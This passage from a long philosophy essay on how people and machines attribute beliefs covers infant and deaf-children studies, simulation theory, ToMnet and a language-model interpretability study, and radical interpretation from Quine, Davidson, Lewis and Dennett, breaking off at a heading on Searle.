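ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, has since tested that simpler ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports on 521 toddlers and 703 adults who watched a cartoon chase through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The animal being chased hid in one box and then switched to the other, and its pursuer either saw this or was away. The pursuer then entered the tunnel, and the researchers recorded which exit the viewers looked at. Adults looked towards the hiding place when the pursuer knew where it was, but did not favour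 it when the pursuer did not know. Toddlers favoured it in both cases. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that the toddlers favoured it more strongly when the pursuer did not know, which nobody had predicted.

Zimmer, who worked on the study, suspects that the film may have been too demanding. More generally, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing more infants does not settle whether a long look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. But *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three newer experiments in which 15-month-olds took false beliefs into account when evaluating people who help others. For now, the infant studies are too unreliable to show whether people have any theory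 of belief before they can talk.

### Simulation

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed that people can often understand others without a theory. Suppose someone wants to predict whether Jay will go to a party. She imagines having what she takes to be his desire to avoid Sally and his belief that Sally will be there. She uses her own decision-making to work out what to do in that position, and decides to stay at home. She doesn't act on this decision, but predicts that Jay will stay at home. She will be right if she has imagined the right states and Jay's mind works like hers. Similarly, a cook who knows no chemistry can find out how a cake will turn out in a friend's oven by baking one in the same make of oven.

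Simulation also works for beliefs. An adult can imagine having left chocolate in a cupboard and gone outside, ask herself where the chocolate is, and attribute the answer to Maxi. A three-year-old may go wrong because she cannot set aside her knowledge that the chocolate is now in the drawer. The false-belief results therefore fit simulation about as well as they fit the use of a theory.

The best argument for simulation is that nobody could list the principles a theory would need. The platitude about Henry's scorpion covers only one inference, but people make inferences about cooking, train times and everything else, and others can usually follow them. Most people predict what a friend will say when she adds 37 and 48 by doing the sum themselves and getting 85. To predict this from a theory, they would need principles about how people add, and similar ones for every other subject. Heal stressed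 that such a theory would also have to specify which considerations are relevant to which questions. Nobody knows how to write that down, but someone who simulates can rely on her own sense of what is relevant.

Stich and Ravenscroft reject simulation, but they agree that a full account would almost certainly need more principles than people can state or even recognise. They take this as a reason to think the theory is tacit. A tacit theory would explain why people cannot state it, but not why a brain that can already add would also store a theory of how people add.

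Critics of simulation reply that people's errors about others suggest missing information. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money for it as people who were handed one. Those who only hear about the experiment tend not to expect this. Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that if people predicted others by running their own decision-making, they would get the answer right, because their own decision-making would show the same quirk. If they use a store of information instead, it may not include the quirk. A simulationist can say that hearing about a ticket is a poor imitation of having chosen one. But unless she can say beforehand when an imitation is good enough, she can explain away any error like this. Other errors fit simulation better. Adults often overestimate how much of their own knowledge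 others share, as one would expect if they start from their own minds and adjust too little.

### A theory in the head or on paper

Philosophers call the everyday theory of mind "folk psychology", and Stich and Ravenscroft show that the term can refer to two things. An *internal* theory is a body of information in the brain that people use when they attribute mental states. An *external* theory collects or systematises the judgements people make, whatever produces them. Linguists disagree similarly about grammars. Some take a grammar to describe rules in the speaker's brain, while others want only a neat system that yields the right judgements about sentences.

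An external theory can exist without an internal one. Suppose Ruth understands other people purely by simulation. A researcher shows her thousands of scenes, writes down what she says each person believes, and looks for principles that would give the same answers. One such principle might be that people who have not seen a thing move believe it is still where it was. Ruth may well agree with this when she hears it, but she did not use it to reach her answers. Lewis's way of defining mental words could still be used, since it requires people only to accept the platitudes, not to consult them.

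A psychologist who finds a principle that predicts children's answers has not yet shown that the children use it, because several quite different sets of principles may fit the same answers equally well. An internal theory also doesn't have to consist of sentences. Stich and Ravenscroft mention networks of simple connected units, which may store information in a form that no single list of principles captures. They think it would make no clear sense to call such a theory true or false.

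### Where general principles are needed

Some successful predictions need no principles about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He could reason from her belief that stopping is safest and her desire to be safe, but he could also rely on the generalization that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people usually rely on such generalizations. John could learn this one by watching traffic, but he could not use it to work out what Betty believed if she drove through the light.

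An observer who knows a person's main beliefs and desires can probably use her own reasoning to work out much of what he will conclude or decide. Her reasoning is less useful for identifying those beliefs and desires in the first place. If he is much like her, imagining herself in his position may be enough. But to judge whether a colour-blind friend believes that a tomato is ripe, Ruth has to know that he cannot tell red from green, which is a general fact about how some people's perception affects their beliefs. She cannot learn this by looking at the tomato herself. The case for general principles is strongest when the subject differs from the observer, and the need for them presumably grows with the difference, as with a dog or a machine.

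An observer also has to understand what she is attributing. Simulating Maxi leaves her with the thought that the chocolate is in the cupboard. To say that Maxi *believes* this, she must understand that a belief can be false and still guide what he does. Theory-theorists think this understanding means knowing a principle. Simulationists can say it takes only the ability to keep a pretended view separate from one's own. The experiments with children are compatible with both positions.

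## Can learned examples do the work of a theory?

Some philosophers think that people may be able to attribute thoughts to others by relying on cases they have already met, without general principles about minds or simulation. On this view, a child often hears remarks like "he thinks it's in the cupboard", adults correct her mistakes, and she comes to use the words in new situations much as everyone else does.

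### Prototypes, agreed cases and stories

The philosopher Paul Churchland based his version on neural networks. *Brainwork* (McCauley 1993) sets out Churchland's view that a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between her neurons, not in stored sentences. A sight or a remark produces a pattern of activity, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Training adjusts the connections until similar cases produce nearby points and the space divides into regions, each with a typical case, or prototype, near its middle. When someone sees a friend rattling the door of a closed shop, the scene might land near others like it, and this would let her recognise that he thought the shop was open without working it out from a law about beliefs.

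McCauley lists several advantages of this account. Recall is fast because there is no list to search, and a network can still give a sensible answer when its input is poor. The account also covers infants and animals, which have no sentences to store. People with different histories can end up with much the same regions, which would help explain why they mostly agree.

Churchland's views fit poorly with doing without a theory, though. He counted the settings of a person's neural connections as her theory of the world, so he thought people do learn a theory from examples, only not one made of sentences. He was also an eliminativist about beliefs, partly because neuroscience seemed unlikely to find anything in the brain with the structure of individual beliefs. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, replies that people also use sentences to describe cooking, and nobody expects to find sentences in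 the food. Saying that Pepa believes the sun will shine may describe what she is generally ready to do and say, whatever form her brain states take. If Clark is right, there can be examples of correct attributions even if there are no sentences in anyone's head.

In another version, from *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein held that people can teach one another words like "pain" only because they mostly agree about the clear cases. On this view, a child learns "he thinks" from situations that adults describe in the same way, such as a man patting his pockets for keys that are on the table. Sellars's Jones needed a theory to decide which of Dick's reports to applaud, but a Wittgensteinian says that real parents just react to the man as other people do, and that this agreement is part of what gives "thinks" its meaning.

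Daniel Hutto suggests that children learn from stories how to give reasons for actions. For example, Little Red Riding Hood walks up to the bed because she thinks her grandmother is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many stories make plain how a character's surroundings, mental states and actions are connected. Stories also weaken an argument nativists often make, that children know more about minds than their surroundings could have taught them, because stories give children more to learn from than the argument assumes.

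### What children learn from conversation

If any of these accounts is right, children who miss out on talk about minds should be slow to understand minds. Deaf children provide a good test, because most have hearing parents who never become fluent signers. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews the evidence. Peterson and Siegal gave three false-belief tasks to 34 deaf children who had learned to sign late. These children were nine years old on average and passed an average of 1.44 tasks. Eleven deaf children with another deaf signer at home averaged 2.73, and hearing children half as old averaged 2.52. The two deaf groups did not differ reliably in age, non-verbal intelligence or their teachers' ratings of their language. Deafness itself therefore does not seem to cause the delay, and the most likely cause is a lack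 of early conversation.

Later conversation may matter too. Meristo and colleagues tested deaf children in Estonia and Sweden on eight tasks. Among children who had signed from birth, those at schools that used sign language averaged 6.59, about the same as hearing children, while those at schools that taught through speech and lip-reading averaged 4.46. Nobody assigned the children to schools at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

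Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested a more extreme group, four deaf Nicaraguans aged 26 to 35 who had never learned a sign language and communicated with their families through gestures they had invented. Each chose the best of three plates of cookies, took the one with four, and found that those cookies were fake. Each then predicted, for a small payment, which plate a newcomer would choose. All four participants picked the plate with two real cookies, as if the newcomer already knew about the fakes. They made the same kind of mistake about a matchbox that contained a key. A lifetime of watching other people had apparently not taught them to expect false beliefs. But of eight hearing adults with little or no schooling, only four passed the cookie test and three the matchbox test, and with groups this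 small the difference could well be due to chance. A study by Morgan and Kegl, also in Nicaragua, found a similar pattern in larger groups. Ten of 11 people who had learned sign language before the age of ten passed a picture-based test, compared with four of 11 who had learned it after twelve.

Training studies come closer to showing cause and effect. Wellman and Peterson spent six weeks teaching deaf children with cartoons in which thought bubbles showed what people were thinking. The children's average score rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while comparison groups barely improved. Tucci and colleagues worked with 12 deaf children who had all failed a false-belief test. After 15 to 18 weeks of practice with sentences such as "She thinks that it is a shoe", eight of them passed, though some might have improved in that time anyway. *Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing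 socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour* describes a study with a better comparison, in which some of 91 children aged nine and ten had four sessions of conversation about mental states while the others discussed physical events. Those who had talked about mental states improved more on advanced tasks, so the benefit did not come from extra conversation alone.

These studies make it very likely that exposure matters, but they do not show how. Meristo and Surian point out that conversation might help children build the concept of belief, trigger an ability they were born with, or give them practice in using one they already have. The practice explanation gets some support from deaf children aged 5 to 12 who failed standard tasks but could still explain, in terms of thoughts, why someone had acted on a false belief. Conversation also contains more than examples, since a parent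 who says "he doesn't know, because he didn't see" comes close to stating a principle. Researchers can at least control which examples a machine gets.

### Machines that learn from behaviour

Until about 2018, programs that attributed goals and beliefs usually had a theory of rational action built in. A programmer wrote down how an agent with given beliefs and desires would plan its route, and the program worked backwards from the route to the mental states, using Bayes's rule:

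P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

Given the path, a combination of beliefs and desires is probable if it was plausible beforehand and would have made that path likely. The theory is in the term P(path | beliefs, desires), which the programmer has to supply.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, tried to do without that term. Their network, ToMnet, received records of simple computer-controlled agents moving about an 11-by-11 maze. Each agent had to reach a star and then go to whichever of four coloured objects it preferred. The agent could see only the 5-by-5 squares around it, while ToMnet's input covered the whole maze. One part of the network summarised four of the agent's past episodes, another summarised the current episode so far, and the last part used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next.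 The researchers did not give the network the information that agents have goals or limited sight. ToMnet also sorted some agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that kept a wall on their left and those that kept one on their right.

For a false-belief test, the researchers sometimes made the objects swap places just as the agent reached the star. Agents that could see the swap stopped heading for the old location of their preferred object, while those that couldn't see it carried on. ToMnet predicted both patterns for 40 new agents, though it somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The researchers then trained ToMnet to state the agents' beliefs as well, using labels they got by training the agents to report where they thought each object was. They acknowledged that beliefs are not so easy to access in the real world.

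Researchers still reuse the design. *ToMCAT* (2025), for example, adapts it to agents that work in teams. But some recent systems again include part of a theory. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network for the cooking game Overcooked that uses labels from the game to learn to detect a predefined list of intentions, such as picking up an onion.

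Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, go further by building in the idea that beliefs and desires together determine where people go. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places, and some wrongly believe that certain places are closed. The network must first estimate what a pedestrian wants and which places he thinks are open, and then predict his destination from these estimates and his path so far. When the combinations of false beliefs were unfamiliar and the whole path was visible, it named the right destination 52% of the time. A network trained on the same labels, but not required to base its predictions on such estimates, managed 44%. A program with a built-in model of how the pedestrians choose routes reached 94%, but it assumed that they take nearly the shortest route, which the simulated pedestrians did. When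 half the path was visible, the two approaches did about equally well.

The belief estimates were poor and added little to the predictions. When Doering and colleagues removed the part of the network that estimates beliefs, the rest predicted destinations almost as well as before. A network can therefore predict what someone will do without correctly estimating what that person believes.

### Many rules fit the same examples

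Suppose a learner has to predict where Maxi, from the false-belief task, will look for the chocolate he left in the cupboard. The table compares three rules the learner might pick up. In the last column, Maxi believes what his mother tells him.

| Rule | Nothing moves | His mother moves the chocolate to a drawer while he is out | He sees her move it, but she later tells him, falsely, that she has put it back |
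|---|---|---|---|
| Maxi looks where the chocolate is | Cupboard | Drawer | Drawer |
| Maxi looks where he last saw it | Cupboard | Cupboard | Drawer |
| Maxi looks where he believes it is | Cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |

If nothing ever moves, all three rules predict correctly, so no number of such episodes can tell us which is correct. A move behind Maxi's back shows that he does not always look where the chocolate is, and his mother's lie shows that he does not always look where he last saw it. But the three episodes also fit a rule that does not mention minds, that people look wherever a thing was to begin with. An episode in which Maxi watches the move and nobody lies to him would refute that rule, but others would survive. For example, few learners will have met anyone old enough to test the rule that people look where they believe a thing is until they turn 110, and after that look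 where it really is.

Doering and colleagues accept that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. Holding back some examples for a test does not avoid this problem. *One Model, Two Minds* (2025) describes a false-belief learner that trains on seven of eight possible situations and is tested on the eighth. Such a test can expose a learner that has merely memorised the seven, but it cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on all eight.

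Saul Kripke gave the problem its most general form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57, and defined a function he called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that she used to mean quus by "plus", so she should say 5 if she is to go on in the same way. Kripke asks what fact about her makes the sceptic wrong. She never told herself "I mean addition, even for large numbers", and if she had, the sceptic could reinterpret those words too. She may well have been disposed to say 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so what she is disposed to say can't be the same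 thing as what she ought to say.

Observers of someone learning the word "believes" may likewise want to predict how she will apply it to new cases, or to know what would make her application correct. The sceptic's challenge is about correctness, so predicting how she will use the word does not answer it.

### Bias and correction

One reply is that no learner takes every possible rule seriously. Children do not consider the rule about 110-year-olds, and neural networks tend to pick up some patterns more easily than others. Rabinowitz and colleagues provide an example. They trained another copy of ToMnet on episodes in which the objects never swapped, so an object always stayed where an agent had seen it. The copy still predicted that agents would mostly ignore swaps they could not see. In training, the agents often had to search for objects that ToMnet could see and they could not, so it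 could have learned that things outside an agent's view have little effect on what the agent does. But something in the way the network learns must have led it to extend that pattern to swaps.

A nativist may say that a bias like this is a theory the learner starts with. That is plausible if the bias concerns minds, for example if children expect from birth that people act on what they have seen. But ToMnet's design, which the researchers describe as very straightforward, included separate parts for an agent's past episodes and its current one, and nothing about sight or belief. A bias can therefore help a learner find a useful rule without being a theory of mind. It can also lead her to a wrong one. Some children may have ended up with the rule that people who have been away get things wrong, so a bias can explain how learners extend their examples to new cases without showing that they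 do so correctly.

Kripke's own answer, drawn from Wittgenstein, relies on other people. He concluded that no fact about the person by herself makes it true that she means plus. Other people say she means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs, and correct her when they don't. This fits the way children learn words like "thinks". But other people have also dealt with only finitely many cases, and they could all be wrong. If everyone taught their children that dogs have no beliefs, a child who said so would pass every check even if dogs do have beliefs.

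A learner can check her predictions against what people do, without her neighbours' agreement. If Maxi goes to the cupboard, a child who said "the drawer" was wrong, whatever everyone else expected. ToMnet likewise got all its corrections on behaviour from what the agents did next. Other people's corrections matter more for the words themselves, and for beliefs that make no visible difference to what someone does. Bias and correction together could probably bring a learner to attribute beliefs as those around her do, but she could not tell from their examples whether those attributions are right.

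### When a tacit theory is more than a name

A theory-theorist can say that a learner who gets new cases right must have a tacit theory, however she acquired it. If "having a tacit theory" means only getting new cases right, this claim is trivially true, and the dispute is about how to use the word "theory".

The philosopher Gareth Evans showed in 1981 how the claim could mean more. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences such as "Harry is bald". One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another knows what each name and predicate means. Both understand all hundred sentences, but only the second uses a single internal state to understand all ten sentences about Harry. If an injury destroys that state, she should lose all ten at once. If she learns a new name from one or two sentences, she should understand the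 other eight or nine without being taught them. The first speaker has no such shared states, so she could learn or lose each sentence separately. On Evans's account, only the second speaker tacitly knows a theory about the parts of sentences.

The same test applies to beliefs. A learner might use one habit to answer stories about chocolate in cupboards and an unrelated habit for stories about keys in pockets. Or she might have a single inner state that registers, in every such story, that the character's belief is out of date. If so, changing that state should change her answers to all of the stories.

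In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on two language models. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In another version, she sees him move it. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. The researchers studied attention heads, small components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They copied the output of one head at a time from one version of a story into the model's processing of the other, and measured how much the answer changed. In the model they studied most closely, heads in the middle and later layers indicated whether Alice's belief was out of date, and heads in still later layers retrieved the name of the street.

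They then replaced Alice's belief with a photograph of the truck, taken before or after the move. They also used short computer programs in which a variable held either a separate copy of a list, which stayed the same when the list changed, or another name for the same list. The model relied on largely the same heads in all three kinds of task. The researchers also extracted the "out of date" signal from each kind of task and added it to 22 of these heads while the model read stories about beliefs. Compared with the belief signal, the photograph signal shifted the answers slightly more, and the program signal shifted them about three-quarters as much. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on the photograph stories, and 36% of the program signal's effect on the programs.

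This passes a test like Evans's, at least for simple stories. A shared state affects the answers across stories about a food truck, dyed hair and a library book, so the model can literally be said to have learned a generalisation. But the generalisation seems to cover any record that no longer matches the world, whether it is a belief, a photograph or a copied list, so it is hard to call it a theory of mind. Sahin and colleagues add that the models may have other mechanisms specific to beliefs that their method did not find.

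People may well be different. The Nicaraguan adults without a sign language did as well as the comparison groups when a photograph no longer matched the scene, and failed only when a belief did not match. In brain scans, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* reports that this region was less selective for mental states in 12 deaf children who were first exposed to sign language late, some as late as age seven. Their responses resembled those of younger children who had used language for about as long. Perhaps conversation gives people something specific to minds that they could not get from dealing with pictures.

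Nobody programmed principles about belief into the language models, but their training text is full of remarks about what people think and why. Their success therefore does not show that a learner could learn to attribute beliefs from cases alone. It is also unclear whether the rule they learned is about belief, since they may track only what a person last saw. A model that did this would get a story wrong if someone watched an object move and later heard, wrongly, that it was back in its old place, but Sahin and colleagues did not test a story of this kind.

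## Does behaviour settle which beliefs and desires a subject has?

Any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. In the 1960s and 1970s, several philosophers asked whether a complete record, covering everything a person would say and do in any circumstances, would narrow these down to one. They imagined an interpreter who starts with no dictionary and no idea what the person thinks.

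### Quine's field linguist

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the question about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Look, a rabbit". Once she has worked out which words mean "yes" and "no", she can test her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The man says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl. Eventually she is confident that he agrees to "Gavagai" whenever she would agree to "Look, a rabbit".

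The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, however, that the same tests support other translations. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear that is still on its head. A second linguist could therefore translate "Gavagai" as "Look, an undetached rabbit part" and pass every test. Pointing at the ear and then at the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, would not settle the matter. The linguists would first have to translate the local phrase for "is the same as", and the second linguist could take it to mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". An odd translation of one word can always be made to fit the tests by an odd translation of another.

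Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that the right one is hard to find. This depends on his view that there is nothing more to meaning than what people's observable behaviour reveals. Someone who rejects that view can accept the story about the rabbit and say only that translators need evidence besides behaviour. Kripke's sceptic about "plus" reached a similar conclusion without Quine's premise, since he also allowed evidence from inside the speaker's mind.

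### Davidson and the principle of charity

Quine's student Donald Davidson wanted to interpret a speaker's beliefs and words together, which leads to a circle. Suppose a woman says a certain sentence whenever it rains. She may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. The interpreter cannot tell what she means without knowing what she believes, and vice versa. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that Davidson breaks the circle by holding one of the two steady. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards.

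The procedure then goes roughly as follows:

1. The interpreter notes which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. He can often see that she accepts a sentence before he knows what it means.
2. He assumes for the time being that most of these sentences are true, and matches each one to the circumstances in which she accepts it.
3. He looks for a manageable set of word meanings and grammatical rules that would give the sentences those meanings.
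4. If no such set makes every sentence true, he treats some of them as mistakes, preferably ones he can explain, such as taking a hare for a rabbit at dusk.

Davidson later tried to base even the first step on something simpler. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) describes how his interpreter starts by observing which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. The interpreter uses the pattern of these preferences to identify an expression that means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". He then uses decision theory, the mathematics of how rational choices depend on probabilities and values, to calculate how strongly the speaker believes each sentence. He only then uses charity to work out what the sentences mean.

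### Lewis and the physical facts

Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, whereas Lewis's has all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted. Lewis also thought that Davidson put too much weight on speech. His own interpreter first works out what Karl believes and wants, treating Karl's speech as one more kind of movement to explain, and then works out what Karl's words mean.

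Two principles guide the first stage. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, then raising it should have been at least as good a choice, given what he believed and wanted, as anything else he could have done. The second is a more careful version of charity. Lewis looks for a single way of learning from experience that would lead to the interpreter's beliefs given the interpreter's life, and to something like Karl's beliefs given Karl's. Unlike a cruder version, this does not give Karl the interpreter's opinions even if he has had no chance to form them. If everyone Karl trusted had told him that whales are fish, the interpreter should attribute that belief to him. Lewis treats desires similarly, but allows that upbringing can change a person's basic tastes, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

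The interpreter then chooses meanings for Karl's sentences under which he and his neighbours mostly try to tell the truth and expect the same of one another. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too much in terms of Karl alone, because facts about others of Karl's kind matter too.

Lewis accepts that some questions about Karl may have no answer. A compulsive thief may have such confused desires that no interpretation fits him perfectly and several fit equally well. But Lewis refuses to believe that two conflicting interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that a principle was missing. He calls this a credo and gives little argument for it.

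### Is charity a theory of mind?

Lewis counts charity among his common-sense platitudes, so his interpreter uses a prior theory. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as holding that standards of rationality are essential to attributing any belief. He does not treat charity as a hypothesis about people that might turn out to be false. If nobody could interpret a creature as mostly consistent and mostly right, he would conclude that it has no beliefs rather than that all its beliefs are wrong.

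This view has some plausibility. A woman can believe that rabbits lay eggs. But if she also seems to believe that they are made of glass, grow on trees and never move, it becomes doubtful that her beliefs are about rabbits. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn objects that if charity were a condition of having beliefs, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world could not arise, which he thinks absurd. This objection would not have troubled Davidson much, since he thought the nature of belief gives people a reason to reject such doubts. McGinn's own method is a more serious challenge. He would first attribute perceptions to a person and then work out her beliefs from them. An interpreter could use it on someone who hallucinates all day and find that most of her recent beliefs are false.

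Even if Davidson is right that charity is a condition of having beliefs, an interpreter needs more than charity. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three charitable interpreters with different opinions will come to different conclusions about the same person. To do better, they need some idea of which mistakes her experience would have led her to make. They could get this from general principles about perception and belief, which would amount to a theory of mind. Or, as simulationists suggest, each could imagine having lived her life and ask what he would now believe. So charity does not by itself show that interpreters need a theory, although Lewis's all-knowing interpreter certainly has one.

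### The price of an umbrella

A small example shows how beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. Clara is going out for the afternoon and will pay up to €1.50 to hire an umbrella. If she is rational in the way decision theorists assume:

the most she will pay = probability of rain × how much she minds getting wet

She may think rain is 50% likely and mind getting wet as much as losing €3, or think it is 25% likely and mind getting wet as much as losing €6. Her expected loss is €1.50 in both cases, since 0.5 × 3 = 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

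To find out how likely a woman thinks rain is, an interpreter offers her a ticket that pays €1 if it rains. She should pay up to 50 cents for it if she thinks rain 50% likely, and up to 25 cents if she thinks it 25% likely. But paying 50 cents shows that she thinks rain 50% likely only if a euro is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. She may value money more on wet days, when she wants taxis and cafés, than on dry days, when she is happy to sit in the park. Say that a euro is worth 2 units to her if it rains and 2/3 of a unit if it stays dry, and that she thinks rain 25% likely. She pays for the ticket before she knows the weather, so each euro she hands over is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 1 unit to her on average. The ticket is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 units, so she will pay 50 cents for it even though she thinks rain only 25% likely.

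| Interpretation of Clara | Value of getting wet | Value of a euro in rain | Value of a euro in the dry | Most she pays for the umbrella | Most she pays for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain 50% likely, steady money | −3 | 1 | 1 | €1.50 | €0.50 |
| Rain 25% likely, steady money | −6 | 1 | 1 | €1.50 | €0.25 |
| Rain 25% likely, money worth more in rain | −6 | 2 | 2/3 | €1.50 | €0.50 |

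More bets of this kind will not help. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule for changing the probability of each state of the world without changing any choice:

new value of an outcome = old value × (old probability of the state ÷ new probability of the state)

The factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 for rain and 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2/3 for dry weather, which gives the figures for Clara. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the value of money does not depend on the state of the world. Leonard Savage, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious", but was willing to accept it until something better was found.

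The assumption can badly mislead an interpreter. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert who is sure that a candidate will win an election. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no money could console her, so she will not pay anything for a ticket that pays out if he wins. An interpreter who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

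Tsakas suggests a way round the problem. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and money would mean more to her if he recovered, so bets on his recovery do not reveal how likely she thinks it is. But suppose he is in a drug trial, and she knows that he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Whether or not he recovers, she will not care which he took, so bets on which he took, settled separately for each outcome, should reveal her beliefs about that. Suppose they show that she thinks it 80% likely that he took the drug if he recovers, and 40% likely if he does not. If *x* is the probability she gives to his recovery, then 0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5, so *x* is 0.25. The interpreter no longer has to assume that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers. He still has to make assumptions about her mind, though they are easier to accept: that she does not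 care about the treatment for its own sake, and that she believes what she was told about the trial.

Baccelli argues that a complete solution has to use preferences that no actual choice could reveal, such as what Clara would prefer if she were certain that the chance of rain was 40%. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), he is more optimistic about what choices can show. Lewis's interpreter also knows Clara's history. If she has just read a forecast that gave a 25% chance of rain, charity favours interpreting her as believing the forecast. But then charity decides between the interpretations, rather than her choices.

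The problem also affects Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson and Lewis both relied on. According to *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, preferences in Jeffrey's theory generally fix only the product of a probability and a value, as with the umbrella. Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities, but it requires people to have preferences about impossible options, such as an act with the same result whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity. Real people may have no such preferences, and no interpreter could offer them the choice.

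### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett thinks that when two interpretations fit a subject's behaviour equally well, there is sometimes no further fact about which is correct. He starts from the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what something will do. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026) quotes Dennett's 1987 instructions for using it. An observer treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. She predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

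DeVita objects that this attributes mental states far too freely. An observer can predict a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but this may have little to do with what goes on inside it. Dennett's reply, developed in *Real Patterns* (1991), is that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are. If a picture made of 10,000 black and white dots shows stripes with 200 misprints, describing the stripes and listing the misprints is quicker than listing every dot. Dennett would say that the stripes are really there, despite the misprints. Similarly, Clara might hire an umbrella, borrow a raincoat or call a taxi. These have little in common as physical movements, but all make sense if she expects rain and wants to stay dry. The pattern is real, but only an observer who assumes she is more or less rational will notice it.

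Someone else might give an equally brief description of the same dots as a chequered pattern with 200 different misprints. Dennett thinks the same can happen with beliefs. Two interpretations of a person may work equally well overall, each dismissing different actions as lapses, and nothing further about the person makes one of them correct. Davidson (2001) reports in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* that Dennett allows this even if the two interpretations lead to different predictions.

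Davidson also accepts that several interpretations can be equally correct, but he denies that this makes beliefs any less real. He compares the interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to describe the same temperatures. In his example, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in the same circumstances as on the ordinary interpretation. Davidson thinks either scheme is correct as long as the interpreter uses it consistently.

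This comparison works better for Rome than for Clara. Changing from Fahrenheit to Celsius never changes which of two rooms is warmer, but the two interpretations that fit Clara's bets disagree about how two of her beliefs compare. She thinks rain is as likely as heads on a fair coin if she thinks it 50% likely, but not if she thinks it 25% likely. So the interpretations are not just different scales for the same facts. Her bets cannot settle whether she thinks rain is as likely as heads, because on both interpretations she would also pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays €1 on heads. Dennett can say that this question has no answer. That might be acceptable for a dog waiting for its dinner, but it is harder to accept for an adult who has just read the forecast.

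### Searle's objection

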